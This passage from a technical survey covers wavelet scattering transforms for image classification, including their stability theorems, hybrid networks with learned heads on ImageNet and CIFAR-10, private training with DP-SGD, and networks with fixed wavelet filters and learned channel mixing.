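A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. The table compares the size of the output for different settings, all with $L=8$.

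| Version | Channels | Map size | Numbers | Relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 0 to 2, J=2 | 243 | 56×56 | 762,048 | 506% |
| Orders 0 to 2, J=3 | 651 | 28×28 | 510,384 | 339% |
| Orders 0 to 2, J=4 | 1,251 | 14×14 | 245,196 | 163% |
| Orders 0 to 2, J=5 | 2,043 | 7×7 | 100,107 | 67% |
| Orders 0 and 1, J=3 | 75 | 28×28 | 58,800 | 39% |

The full transform produces more values than the image contains at every setting up to $J=4$. At $J=5$ it produces fewer, but it has lost visible detail. Oyallon, Belilovsky and colleagues therefore drop the second-order coefficients in *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018). At $J=3$ this leaves 75 channels and 61% fewer values than the image.

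Even an enlarged output can reduce the computation in later layers, because the computation in a convolution grows in proportion to the number of positions, and a 28×28 map has 64 times fewer positions than the image. The transform is also fast on modern hardware. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon and colleagues wrote a GPU program that processed 128 colour images of 256×256 pixels in 0.71 seconds at $J=2$. An earlier CPU program took 160 seconds.

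### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees compare the scattering coefficients of two images. The distance $\|x-y\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, and $\|S_Jx-S_Jy\|$ is the same quantity calculated over all scattering coefficients. The transform never expands distances:

$$\|S_Jx-S_Jy\|\le\|x-y\|$$

This holds for every pair of images, provided that the filters' combined squared response is at most 1 at every frequency. Under that condition, the convolutions do not increase the total distance. The modulus doesn't either, because $\big||a|-|b|\big|\le|a-b|$ for any two complex numbers. At each order, the transform outputs one part of the result and passes the rest on, so the combined distance across all outputs cannot exceed the original distance. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) extends the result to data on much more general domains than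 flat images.

The inequality sets no lower limit on the distance between coefficients, so very different images can have similar coefficients. A photograph and its negative, for example, differ only in the blurred order-0 map. Their coefficients at orders 1 and 2 are identical because reversing the sign of a response does not change its modulus.

The guarantee applies to the raw coefficients, but classifiers often receive rescaled ones. Oyallon and colleagues standardize each coefficient before passing it to the learned layers, which includes dividing it by its standard deviation. For coefficients that vary little, this division magnifies differences, so the factor of 1 in the inequality no longer holds.

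Mallat also proves that the transform preserves energy, $\|S_Jx\|=\|x\|$, if it includes all orders and the wavelets meet stricter conditions. One of these conditions is that the combined squared response of the filters equals 1 at every frequency. For the Morlet wavelets that Bruna and Mallat used for classification, it ranges from 0.75 to 1, so the transform still doesn't expand distances, but the energy theorem doesn't strictly apply. Even if the transform preserved energy, this would not guarantee that an image is recoverable, since many different images have the same energy.

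For an image that moves by $c$ pixels, written $L_cx$, the bound is

$$\|S_J(L_cx)-S_Jx\|\le C\,m\,2^{-J}|c|\,\|x\|$$

where $m$ is the number of orders, which is 3 for orders 0 to 2, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the image. Increasing $J$ by one doubles the averaging window and halves the bound. The transform is therefore approximately invariant to shifts much smaller than $2^J$ pixels. Exact invariance holds only in the limit of an infinitely large window.

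A deformation moves each point by its own displacement $\tau(u)$, so that the new image is $L_\tau x(u)=x(u-\tau(u))$. The corresponding bound is

$$\|S_J(L_\tau x)-S_Jx\|\le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\max\!\left(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty},1\right)+\|H\tau\|_\infty\right)$$

The terms measure different aspects of the deformation:

- $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement.
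- $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ is the strongest local stretching. The theorem requires it to be at most ½.
- $\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points.
- $\|H\tau\|_\infty$ measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place. The displacement must be smooth enough for this to exist.

For example, suppose a handwritten digit's strokes reach 10 pixels from its centre. If the digit is enlarged by 5%, the largest displacement is half a pixel, the stretching is 0.05 everywhere, and opposite ends move one pixel relative to each other. At $J=3$, the bracket is about $0.06+0.15+0=0.21$. A 10% enlargement doubles every term and therefore the bound. For images of limited extent and a large enough window, Mallat absorbs the displacement and the logarithm into the constant, so only the stretching and its rate of change remain.

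Scattering is stable to deformation, unlike the Fourier modulus, which measures the strength of each frequency over the whole image. Shifting an image leaves its Fourier modulus unchanged, but a small change of size can alter it drastically. Stripes 5.3 pixels apart make 42 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Stretching them so that their frequency falls by 5% reduces this to 39.9 cycles and moves their energy to a different place in the spectrum. The same stretch moves the energy of finer stripes further. By contrast, the response of a wavelet tuned to the original stripes changes by less than 1%, because wavelets respond to a range of frequencies that is proportionally wider for finer stripes.

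The constant $C$ has no stated numerical value, so the bounds show how the change grows with a deformation but don't predict the size of the change for a given image. Mallat proved the bounds for the stricter class of wavelets and for outputs at every position. In practice, subsampling makes the result depend somewhat on where the sampling grid falls, and Oyallon and colleagues compensate by cropping the training images at random.

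Many everyday changes also fall outside the theorems. If an object moves in front of a background, the displacement jumps at the object's outline and so is not smooth. Changes in lighting do not move points. A small rotation counts as a small deformation, but a quarter-turn doesn't. A quarter-turn rotates the maps and moves each response to the channel for the new orientation, so a later stage has to recognise that the object is the same.

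### What averaging loses

Larger windows make scattering less sensitive to movement, but they also bring the scattering coefficients of different images closer together. Mallat proves that increasing $J$ never increases the distance between two images' coefficients, whether the images show the same object or different ones.

Oyallon and colleagues tested how much of an image the scattering transform preserves by trying to reconstruct it from its coefficients at orders 0 to 2. They started from faint random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise $\|S_Jx-S_Jy\|$, where $x$ is the original and $y$ the reconstruction. The result stopped improving after about 200 steps. They did this for a 256×256 colour image at each $J$ from 2 to 7.

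| Scale | Window | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| J=2 to 4 | 4 to 16 pixels | Good |
| J=5 and 6 | 32 and 64 pixels | Several corners and borders missing; some details blurred or in the wrong place |
| J=7 | 128 pixels | Mostly texture; colours out of register and strong artefacts |

Gradient descent can fail to find the original image even when the coefficients determine it, so a poor reconstruction does not prove that information is missing. At $J=5$ and 6, however, the coefficients of the reconstruction almost matched those of the original. Visibly different images can therefore have nearly the same coefficients at these scales, so no classifier could reliably distinguish them from the coefficients alone. The result for $J=7$ is harder to interpret, partly because Oyallon and colleagues attribute some of the artefacts to their implementation of the largest wavelets. They used $J$ below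 5 in their classification networks.

Order 2 seems to make larger windows usable. When Oyallon and colleagues reconstructed two photographs from orders 0 and 1 alone, fine structure survived in the right place at $J=3$ but not at $J=4$. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means a closer match) fell from 26 to 20 decibels for one photograph and from 23 to 19 for the other. They therefore chose $J=3$ for the compressed version.

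Good reconstruction is possible even though the modulus discards the phase, the part of the response that gives the exact position of the stripes. Neighbouring wavelets overlap in frequency, and for suitable wavelets the moduli of all the responses, together with the blurred image, determine the original. Bruna and Mallat conclude that information is lost mainly in the averaging. This does not establish whether a classifier would benefit from receiving the phase directly.

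### Results with simple classifiers

If the coefficients already remove the variation that makes a task difficult, a simple classifier should be enough. Bruna and Mallat tested this on MNIST, which contains 28×28 images of handwritten digits. One classifier calculated the average scattering vector for each digit and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which the training examples varied around it. It then assigned a new image to the digit whose average fitted best, ignoring differences along those directions. Another was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns boundaries between the classes. The table gives error rates in percent.

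| Training images | Pixels + SVM | Scattering + PCA | Scattering + SVM | Learned CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With few examples, fixed filters and PCA did better than a CNN with learned filters. This advantage disappeared at 10,000 images, although an SVM on the same coefficients still had the lowest error with the full training set. The CNN results predate 2012, so they do not show how a current network would perform. Although order 2 has a small share of the energy, removing it raised the SVM's error on the full training set from 0.43% to 0.62%.

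Digits suit the transform because people write the same digit with slightly different slants, widths and positions, which are mostly small deformations. The stability theorem implies that these changes move the scattering vector only a little. Bruna and Mallat say the movement is also roughly linear, so a few directions can describe most versions of a digit. With 40,000 training images, they used 140 directions per digit, which left 2% of the energy unexplained. The directions for the best-fitting wrong digit left about four times as much. Cross-validation (testing each setting on training images held back from the fit) selected a window of 8 pixels, about the largest distance that writing style moves a stroke.

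Large rotations are harder because the transform is not invariant to them, so the PCA classifier had to treat rotation as additional directions of variation. On a version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, its error was 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for a CNN. With orders 0 and 1 alone, removing the rotation directions also removed much of what distinguishes the digits, and the error rose to 8%.

The transform also suits textures such as cloth or gravel, because their statistics are the same everywhere. The position of a particular thread or stone is irrelevant, so averaging over the whole image does no harm and makes the estimate of the statistics more precise. On the Brodatz texture collection, Bruna and Mallat found that random variation in the coefficients fell from 85% of the image energy at $J=1$ to 2.5% at $J=7$.

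Bruna and Mallat then classified photographs of 61 materials from the CUReT database, which vary in viewing angle and lighting, using 46 training images per material. A PCA classifier had an error of 17% on raw pixels, 1% on the Fourier spectrum, 0.5% on scattering orders 0 and 1, and 0.2% when order 2 was added. They also show two textures that have the same Fourier spectrum but differently arranged details. Order 1 cannot separate them, but order 2 can because it records how the strength of the stripes varies.

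Photographs of objects vary in ways that the theorems do not cover. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, trained a linear SVM on scattering coefficients from Caltech-101 and the larger Caltech-256. Unlike the transform described above, their second layer also applied wavelets across the orientation channels. They compared this scattering representation with the early layers of a CNN trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

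| Features | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, 1 layer | 51.2 | 19.3 |
| Learned CNN, 1 layer | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| Scattering, 2 layers | 68.8 | 34.6 |
| Learned CNN, 2 layers | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| Learned CNN, 7 layers | 85.5 | 72.6 |

Two fixed layers were about as useful as two learned ones, slightly better on Caltech-101 and worse on Caltech-256. The Caltech-256 scattering results were for greyscale images, and colour added 1.5% on Caltech-101. The full CNN did far better on both datasets, and a third layer of wavelets did not reduce the scattering network's errors. Oyallon and colleagues later obtained 62.8% on Caltech-101 using the standard transform with a linear SVM.

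The gap may arise because objects of the same class can differ by more than a small deformation. Two chairs, for example, may differ in the number of legs, the shape of the back and the material. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged that datasets like Caltech-101 contain this kind of variation and proposed learning further layers on top of a fixed transform. Results on ImageNet support their proposal. Oyallon and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on scattering coefficients and reached 17.4% top-1 accuracy, above the published 12.9% for a CNN with random filters but far below the 56.9% for the fully trained AlexNet.

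## Learned networks on top of a fixed scattering transform

Hybrid networks keep the scattering transform fixed and train a head on its output to handle the variation that the wavelets leave in place. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) designed two such heads, and they extended the work in 2018. One head processes each small image patch separately until its last layers, while the other is a standard deep CNN without its early stages.

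### A local encoder

The first design uses $J=4$, so a 224×224 colour image becomes a 14×14 map with 1,251 channels. Three 1×1 convolutions with 1,024 output channels each then process every position identically. Three fully connected layers combine the 196 positions and score the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Before the fully connected layers, each value depends on a patch of about 16×16 pixels. The averaging window is 16 pixels wide, and the transform keeps one set of coefficients every 16 pixels, so neighbouring sets describe adjacent patches. The patch size is approximate because the window fades gradually, and Oyallon and colleagues put the width of the filters at less than 32 pixels. Adding more 1×1 convolutions doesn't enlarge the patch, since they ignore neighbouring positions. By comparison, a value in AlexNet's second layer depends on 51×51 pixels.

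The encoder gets all its information about shape within a patch from the wavelets. If it received a greyscale image directly, its 1×1 convolutions could respond only to the brightness of each individual pixel.

On ImageNet, this network reached 57.0% top-1 accuracy, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet. AlexNet had the higher top-5 accuracy, at 80.1% versus 79.6%. The hybrid also beat two systems that encoded SIFT descriptors, which reached 55.6% and 54.3% top-1. Those systems used about 20,000 descriptors per image, while the hybrid used 196 positions. A network can therefore match AlexNet without combining information from different patches until its last three layers, which Oyallon and colleagues found surprising.

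The learned layers account for most of the accuracy, since a linear classifier on the same coefficients scored 17.4%. They can also be large. If the first fully connected layer takes in all 14×14×1,024 values, as the description implies, it alone has about 306 million weights, five times as many as all of AlexNet. The encoder is easier to analyse mainly because its inputs have known scales and orientations, which let Oyallon and colleagues study how its first layer handles rotation.

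### A shortened ResNet

The second head is a residual network (ResNet), whose blocks add their input to the result of a few convolutions. This makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 has 18 learned layers, with eight blocks in four stages. Oyallon and colleagues replaced its early stages with a scattering transform at $J=3$, kept two stages of two blocks each, and called the resulting ten-layer head ResNet-10. Its first convolution reduces the 651 scattering channels to 256.

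Trained with the same settings on ImageNet, the hybrid reached 68.7% top-1 accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 68.9%. The sampling error on 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points for each network, so this difference means little. The hybrid has eight fewer learned layers but slightly more learned weights, 12.8 million compared with 11.7 million. Fixing the early layers saves few weights because most of a ResNet's weights are in the later ones.

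The hybrid did less well on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and colleagues used $J=2$, which gives 8×8 maps with 243 channels, and based the head on a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than a standard ResNet. The hybrid reached 93.1% accuracy, while ordinary wide ResNets with 16 and 28 layers reached 95.7% and 96.0%. It made about 60% more errors than the 16-layer network. Oyallon and colleagues note that they mostly reused training settings that other researchers had heavily tuned for networks that start from pixels. The small images may also be a factor, since the head receives only 64 positions, compared with 784 on ImageNet.

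In the extended version, Oyallon and colleagues tested whether learned layers could replace the scattering transform. They trained a hybrid to 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze its head, and trained a five-layer CNN to take the transform's place. Accuracy fell by about one point. An ordinary CNN could therefore supply almost equally useful features, even though the test favoured scattering because the head had been trained on its output. The CNN has none of the transform's stability guarantees.

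### First-order scattering as compressed input

In *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform*, Oyallon and colleagues trained heads on a scattering transform with $J=3$ and no order 2. Omitting order 2 lowered ImageNet accuracy with the ResNet-10 head from 68.7% to 67.7%. They concluded that order 2 adds little that a CNN can use when training data is plentiful and the averaging window is small.

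The smaller transform made it practical to train larger heads. A 50-layer hybrid reached 74.5%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained the same way. The table compares speed and memory on one graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Speed is the time the learned layers take to process a batch of 64 images, and memory is the largest number of images that fit on the card during training.

| Network | Time for 64 images | Images that fit in memory |
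|---|---|---|
| First-order scattering + ResNet-50 | 0.072 s | 175 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.095 s | 120 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.158 s | 70 |

The hybrid's learned layers were 24% faster than ResNet-50, and 46% more images fitted in memory. The speedup is less certain than the memory saving, because the timing starts after the scattering transform has finished. For the hybrid to remain faster on new images, the transform would have to process all 64 in less than 0.023 seconds. In earlier timings by Oyallon and colleagues on a different graphics card, the full second-order transform was far slower, taking 1.52 seconds for 128 images of 256×256 pixels at $J=3$. The first-order version needs many fewer convolutions, but the paper doesn't report how long it takes.

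Oyallon and colleagues also used their ImageNet-trained networks for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a system makes more correct detections and fewer false ones. On Pascal VOC 2007, which has about 5,000 training images, the hybrid scored 73.3, compared with 70.5 for ResNet-50 and 72.5 for ResNet-101. On COCO, which has 115,000, the hybrid scored 32.2, compared with 31.0 for ResNet-50 and 34.5 for ResNet-101. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 on both datasets despite being less accurate on ImageNet, but it beat ResNet-101 only on Pascal VOC. A stronger detection system had already scored 41.8 on COCO.

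### How the gap depends on the reference network

Whether a hybrid looks competitive depends on which network it is compared with. The second-order ResNet-10 hybrid matches VGG-16, an older network, with less than a tenth of its 138 million weights, but trails ResNet-200 by almost ten points. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of similar design and size, trained the same way.

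| ImageNet reference | Accuracy | Learned weights | Closest hybrid | Accuracy | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 11.7M | Orders 0 to 2 + ResNet-10 | 68.7% | 12.8M |
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 11.7M | Orders 0 and 1 + ResNet-10 | 67.7% | 11.4M |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 25.6M | Orders 0 and 1 + ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 27.8M |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.9% | 68.9M | Orders 0 and 1 + wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.2% | 107.2M |

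The hybrids nearly match only the smallest reference network, and only with order 2. With orders 0 and 1, they trail by 1.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, and the widest one has 56% more weights than its reference. The gap also depends on the training procedure, since the original published ResNet-50 scored 75.3%, which would halve the hybrid's deficit to 0.8 points. Oyallon and colleagues didn't combine the larger heads with order 2 because training would have taken too long, so it is unknown whether that would close the gap.

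These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022 the best published result on ImageNet was 91.0% (De, Berrada and colleagues, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022).

### Adding scattering features to learned layers

Minskiy and Bober (2022), in *Efficient Hybrid Network*, tried to close the accuracy gap by keeping the learned early layers and adding scattering features to them. They inserted two fusion blocks near the beginning of EfficientNet, a family of compact CNNs. Each block joins first-order scattering maps to the output of the previous layer. It then applies a 3×3 convolution to each channel separately, rescales the channels by their estimated usefulness, and mixes them with a 1×1 convolution. Training can therefore determine how much the network uses the scattering features.

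They trained all the networks from scratch and evaluated them with a version of mAP for classification, which measures how well a network ranks images of each class above other images. The table shows results for EfficientNet-B0 and the larger B3 with their basic fusion block.

| Dataset | B0 | B0 with scattering | B3 | B3 with scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 54.2 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 52.4 |
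| Flowers-102 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| CoronaHack (chest scans, 2 classes) | 92.6 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| CoronaHack (chest scans, 3 classes) | 85.7 | 87.7 | 80.6 | 85.4 |

Minskiy and Bober tested nine variants of the fusion block, which beat plain EfficientNet in 68 of 72 comparisons. The average gain was 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 2.8 for B3. When they removed the scattering features but kept the blocks, the score fell by 5.1 points on average, to below that of plain EfficientNet-B0, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gain.

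The result doesn't show that hybrids have caught up in general, because the largest dataset had about 24,000 training images and there was no ImageNet test. The baselines also look weak, since B3 did worse than the smaller B0 on three of the four tasks. Training and inference became about 60% slower because each fusion block recalculates the scattering features. Minskiy and Bober don't report memory use.

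The design is also much less transparent than a fixed front end. Some learned filters still operate directly on the pixels, so information can reach the head without passing through the scattering transform. An inspector who knows the wavelets exactly therefore can't determine from them alone what the head receives.

### Small training sets

Hybrids had their clearest advantage with few labelled images. Oyallon and colleagues trained a 12-layer hybrid and a 16-layer wide ResNet on small, class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10. The table gives the average accuracy and standard error over five subsets, then the results for the full dataset.

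| Training images | Wide ResNet | Hybrid | Hybrid's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7% ± 0.8 | 38.9% ± 1.2 | +4.2 |
| 500 | 46.5% ± 1.4 | 54.7% ± 0.6 | +8.2 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% ± 1.8 | 62.0% ± 1.1 | +2.0 |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 93.1% | −2.6 |

The margin is far larger than the uncertainty at 500 images, but the two are about equal at 1,000. The transform already makes features insensitive to small shifts and deformations, so the head doesn't have to learn this from examples. With more data, an ordinary network can learn it and also adapt its early filters to the task. The experiment doesn't show exactly where ordinary networks overtake the hybrid, because it didn't test any training sets between 1,000 and 50,000 images.

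STL-10 consists of 96×96 images in ten classes. Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid on the dataset's ten standard subsets of 1,000 labelled images and reached an average accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best published CNN trained only on labelled images. The comparison isn't matched because the two networks had different architectures, but the CNN had the advantage of being tuned on the 4,000 labelled images left out of each subset, which Oyallon and colleagues didn't use. With all 5,000 labelled images, the hybrid reached 87.6%.

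Minskiy and Bober found the same tendency in their design. Its average advantage over EfficientNet-B0 grew from 3.4 points with all the training data to 4.1 with half and 4.8 with a quarter. The advantage varied widely between datasets. With a quarter of the data, it was 7.8 points on Caltech-256 but only 0.9 on the three-class chest scans.

### Training with differential privacy

A trained network can leak details of its training images. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that adding or removing one training example changes the trained model very little. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of models $S$,

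$$P[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=1$, one example can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=3$ the factor is 20, and at $\varepsilon=8$ it is almost 3,000.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the program calculates a gradient for every image in a batch of size $B$ and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise:

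$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac1B\sum_i\mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla\ell_i(w)\big)+\frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi\right)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell_i$ is the error on image $i$, $\sigma$ sets the noise level and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget $\varepsilon$, so training can't continue until the noise averages out. A scattering transform uses none of the budget because the designer chooses its filters without looking at the private images.

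*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) compares private training on scattering features with private training of CNNs on pixels. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=3$, the CNN reached 59.2% accuracy, a linear classifier on scattering features reached 67.0%, and a small CNN on the same features reached 69.3%. The best previous CNN result was 66.2% at $\varepsilon=7.53$, which the linear classifier matched at $\varepsilon=2.6$. The scattering features also made training less sensitive to its settings. The linear classifier's worst configuration scored 59.5%, slightly above the CNN's best.

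Tramèr and Boneh improved accuracy by rescaling the features. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, a non-private linear classifier reached 58.0% without rescaling and 70.7% when they standardized each channel using its mean and variance over the training set. Those statistics come from private images, so estimating them uses some of the privacy budget. Normalizing each image separately uses none of the budget, and the classifier then reached 67.8%.

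Tramèr and Boneh traced the advantage of scattering under DP-SGD to faster learning. Private training works best with step sizes about ten times smaller than usual, so that the noise averages out. At these step sizes, models with scattering features learned faster than the CNN even without noise, so they got further before the privacy budget ran out. Tramèr and Boneh ruled out the explanation that scattering leaves fewer weights for DP-SGD to add noise to. Their linear classifier had more weights than the CNN on MNIST, and shrinking the CIFAR-10 CNN to about the size of the linear classifier changed its accuracy little.

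More data had a similar effect, because each example then uses less of the privacy budget per step. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10 and found that the CNN needed about ten times the original amount of data to overtake scattering, an increase few hospitals could achieve with their scans.

Later work reduced the advantage without adding data. De and colleagues trained wide ResNets from pixels with large batches, different normalization, and gradients averaged over several altered copies of each image. They improved on earlier published results only at $\varepsilon=3$ and above. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports a method that did better at $\varepsilon=1$ but worse at $\varepsilon=8$. The table compares these results on CIFAR-10, all obtained without public images.

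| Private training method | ε=1 | ε=2 | ε=3 | ε=4 | ε=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering + linear classifier (Tramèr and Boneh) | – | – | 67.0% | – | – |
| Scattering + small CNN (Tramèr and Boneh) | – | – | 69.3% | – | – |
| Wide ResNet from pixels (De and colleagues) | 56.8% | 65.9% | – | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* | 64.4% | – | 71.1% | – | 72.8% |

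Looser privacy budgets favour learned features because the scattering features limit a simple classifier's accuracy. Even when trained without privacy constraints, Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifier reached only 71.1% accuracy.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a much higher 82.96% at $\varepsilon=1$. However, its method protects only the images, not their labels, so its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's.

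Learned features can also do better at tight privacy budgets if the network learns them before private training. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Tang and colleagues, who first trained a wide ResNet on images generated by random processes. This pretraining requires no real photographs, public or private. According to the paper, the approach outperformed both scattering and the from-scratch results of De and colleagues on CIFAR-10, even when private training was limited to a linear classifier.

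### Comparison with pretrained networks

The small-data experiments of Oyallon and colleagues and of Minskiy and Bober don't compare against a network pretrained on a large public dataset, which is where someone with few labelled images would usually start today. The closest comparison is on STL-10, where an earlier method that first learned features from 100,000 unlabelled images reached 75.4%. The hybrid reached 76.0%, effectively a tie, without using those images.

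Pretrained features had already outperformed scattering in other tests. Oyallon and colleagues report that linear classifiers on ImageNet reached 22.3% to 34.7% accuracy with features that networks had learned without labels, compared with 17.4% for scattering. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class, a linear classifier scored 62.8% on raw scattering coefficients, 82.9% on the output of the local encoder trained on ImageNet, and 87.7% on features from the ResNet-10 hybrid trained on ImageNet. Most of the improvement on Caltech-101 therefore came from layers trained on ImageNet, a larger dataset.

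The comparison is most direct in private training. Tramèr and Boneh privately trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had been trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The classifier reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2$, about 22 points above the best accuracy of their linear scattering classifier without privacy. De and colleagues reached 94.7% at $\varepsilon=1$ by privately training a network they had pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. That is higher than the 93.1% of the non-private hybrid trained on all of CIFAR-10.

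Other studies support this finding. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) found that learned features were more effective than scattering features in private training. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) claims new best private results on CIFAR-10 and the medical dataset CAMELYON17, using a two-layer network trained on synthetic feature vectors.

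On small datasets of ordinary photographs, scattering improves on training from scratch, but pretraining gives a larger gain. Networks can also use both. In the detection experiments, the hybrid and the ordinary ResNets were all pretrained on ImageNet, and the hybrid still scored 2.8 points higher than ResNet-50 on the smaller dataset.

The case for scattering is stronger when no suitable pretrained network is available. Mokhtari and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 is a poor test of private learning because its images resemble those in public datasets, whereas medical images may not. They also note that legal, ethical or computational constraints can rule out the use of large uncurated datasets. Their proposed benchmark therefore uses chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and includes scattering among the methods that need no public data.

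Most recent hybrids are built for specialised images or for research into how networks learn. *Beyond classification* (2026) uses a scattering transform with $J=2$ and eight orientations, followed by a small CNN, to identify merging galaxies in 36×36 images that include an infrared channel. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* uses the fixed transform as a baseline in a case study on textures. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) trains only the channel mixing around fixed wavelets.

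*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) proves that some scattering networks separate classes poorly, although good ones are easy to construct. No hybrid with a current large architecture appears to have been tested on ImageNet in 2025 or 2026, so the best evidence at that scale is still from 2018.

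## Fixed spatial filters at every layer, with learned channel mixing

In most hybrid networks, the head still learns spatial filters. Zarka and colleagues instead fixed the spatial filters throughout the network. Every layer applies the same wavelets, and training changes only the final linear classifier and the 1×1 convolutions between the wavelet layers. Their network matches ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can reach that accuracy without learning spatial filters.

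### Separating and concentrating classes

A linear classifier works well when the features of each class form a tight cluster and the centres of the clusters are far apart. Zarka and colleagues measure this with the Fisher ratio:

$$\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\|\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\mu_c\big\|^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ relative to the overall average, and $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class. The ratio is the mean squared distance of the class averages from the overall average, in units of the spread within classes. A layer can increase it by moving the class averages apart (separation) or by reducing the spread within classes (concentration).

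Raw photographs have a low ratio because objects appear in different places. Thousands of ship photographs average to an almost uniform image, as do thousands of dog photographs, so the class centres differ mainly in colour. A linear classifier on the pixels of CIFAR-10 has an error of 60.5%. MNIST digits are centred, so the average 3 looks different from the average 8, and a linear classifier has an error of 7.4%.

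Zarka and colleagues first tried the two operations separately, in small networks with one layer of learned filters. Taking the absolute value of the filter responses separates the centres, while shrinking the responses towards zero concentrates the clusters. On MNIST they worked about equally well, with errors of 1.3% and 1.4%. On CIFAR-10 the absolute value did much better, with an error of 28.1% compared with 34.8%, as expected if the centres nearly coincide at the start.

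### One block of the network

The full network repeats a four-step block once for each scale. The block first convolves every incoming channel with a blur and eight oriented Morlet wavelets, and keeps every second position in each direction. Each wavelet comes in four versions, a quarter of a cycle apart, so each incoming channel produces 33 outgoing ones.

A ReLU then sets the negative wavelet responses to zero and leaves the blurred channels unchanged. This separates the class centres. Before the ReLU, a wavelet's average response is close to zero for every class, because the stripes in different photographs fall in different places and cancel out. If the responses are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, their average after the ReLU is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. Suppose $s$ is 2 for one class and 1 for another, because the first has stronger vertical edges.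 The averages become 0.8 and 0.4, and a linear classifier can use the difference. Each wavelet has a copy with reversed signs, so the ReLU loses no information. Zarka and colleagues prove that it therefore never lowers the Fisher ratio or raises the error of the best linear classifier.

Wavelets and ReLUs alone would multiply the amount of data by 8.25 in each block, or by about 315,000 after six blocks. The standard scattering transform limits this growth by averaging over the phases of each wavelet and dropping every path with more than two wavelets. Zarka and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with a learned 1×1 convolution that leaves between 64 and 512 channels. They constrained it to be an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions in channel space and discards the rest. A projection is linear, so it can't improve class separation by itself, but it can discard variation irrelevant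 to the classes and select channel combinations that the next block's wavelets and ReLU will separate well.

The last step concentrates the clusters. A second learned 1×1 convolution expands the channels, from 64 to 512 in the first block of the ImageNet network. The program applies soft-thresholding,

$$\rho_t(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)\max(|u|-\lambda,0)$$

and then uses the same learned weights in reverse to return to 64 channels. A formula sets $\lambda$ from the numbers of channels. In the first block it is 0.53, so a value of 2 becomes 1.47 and a value of −0.4 becomes 0.

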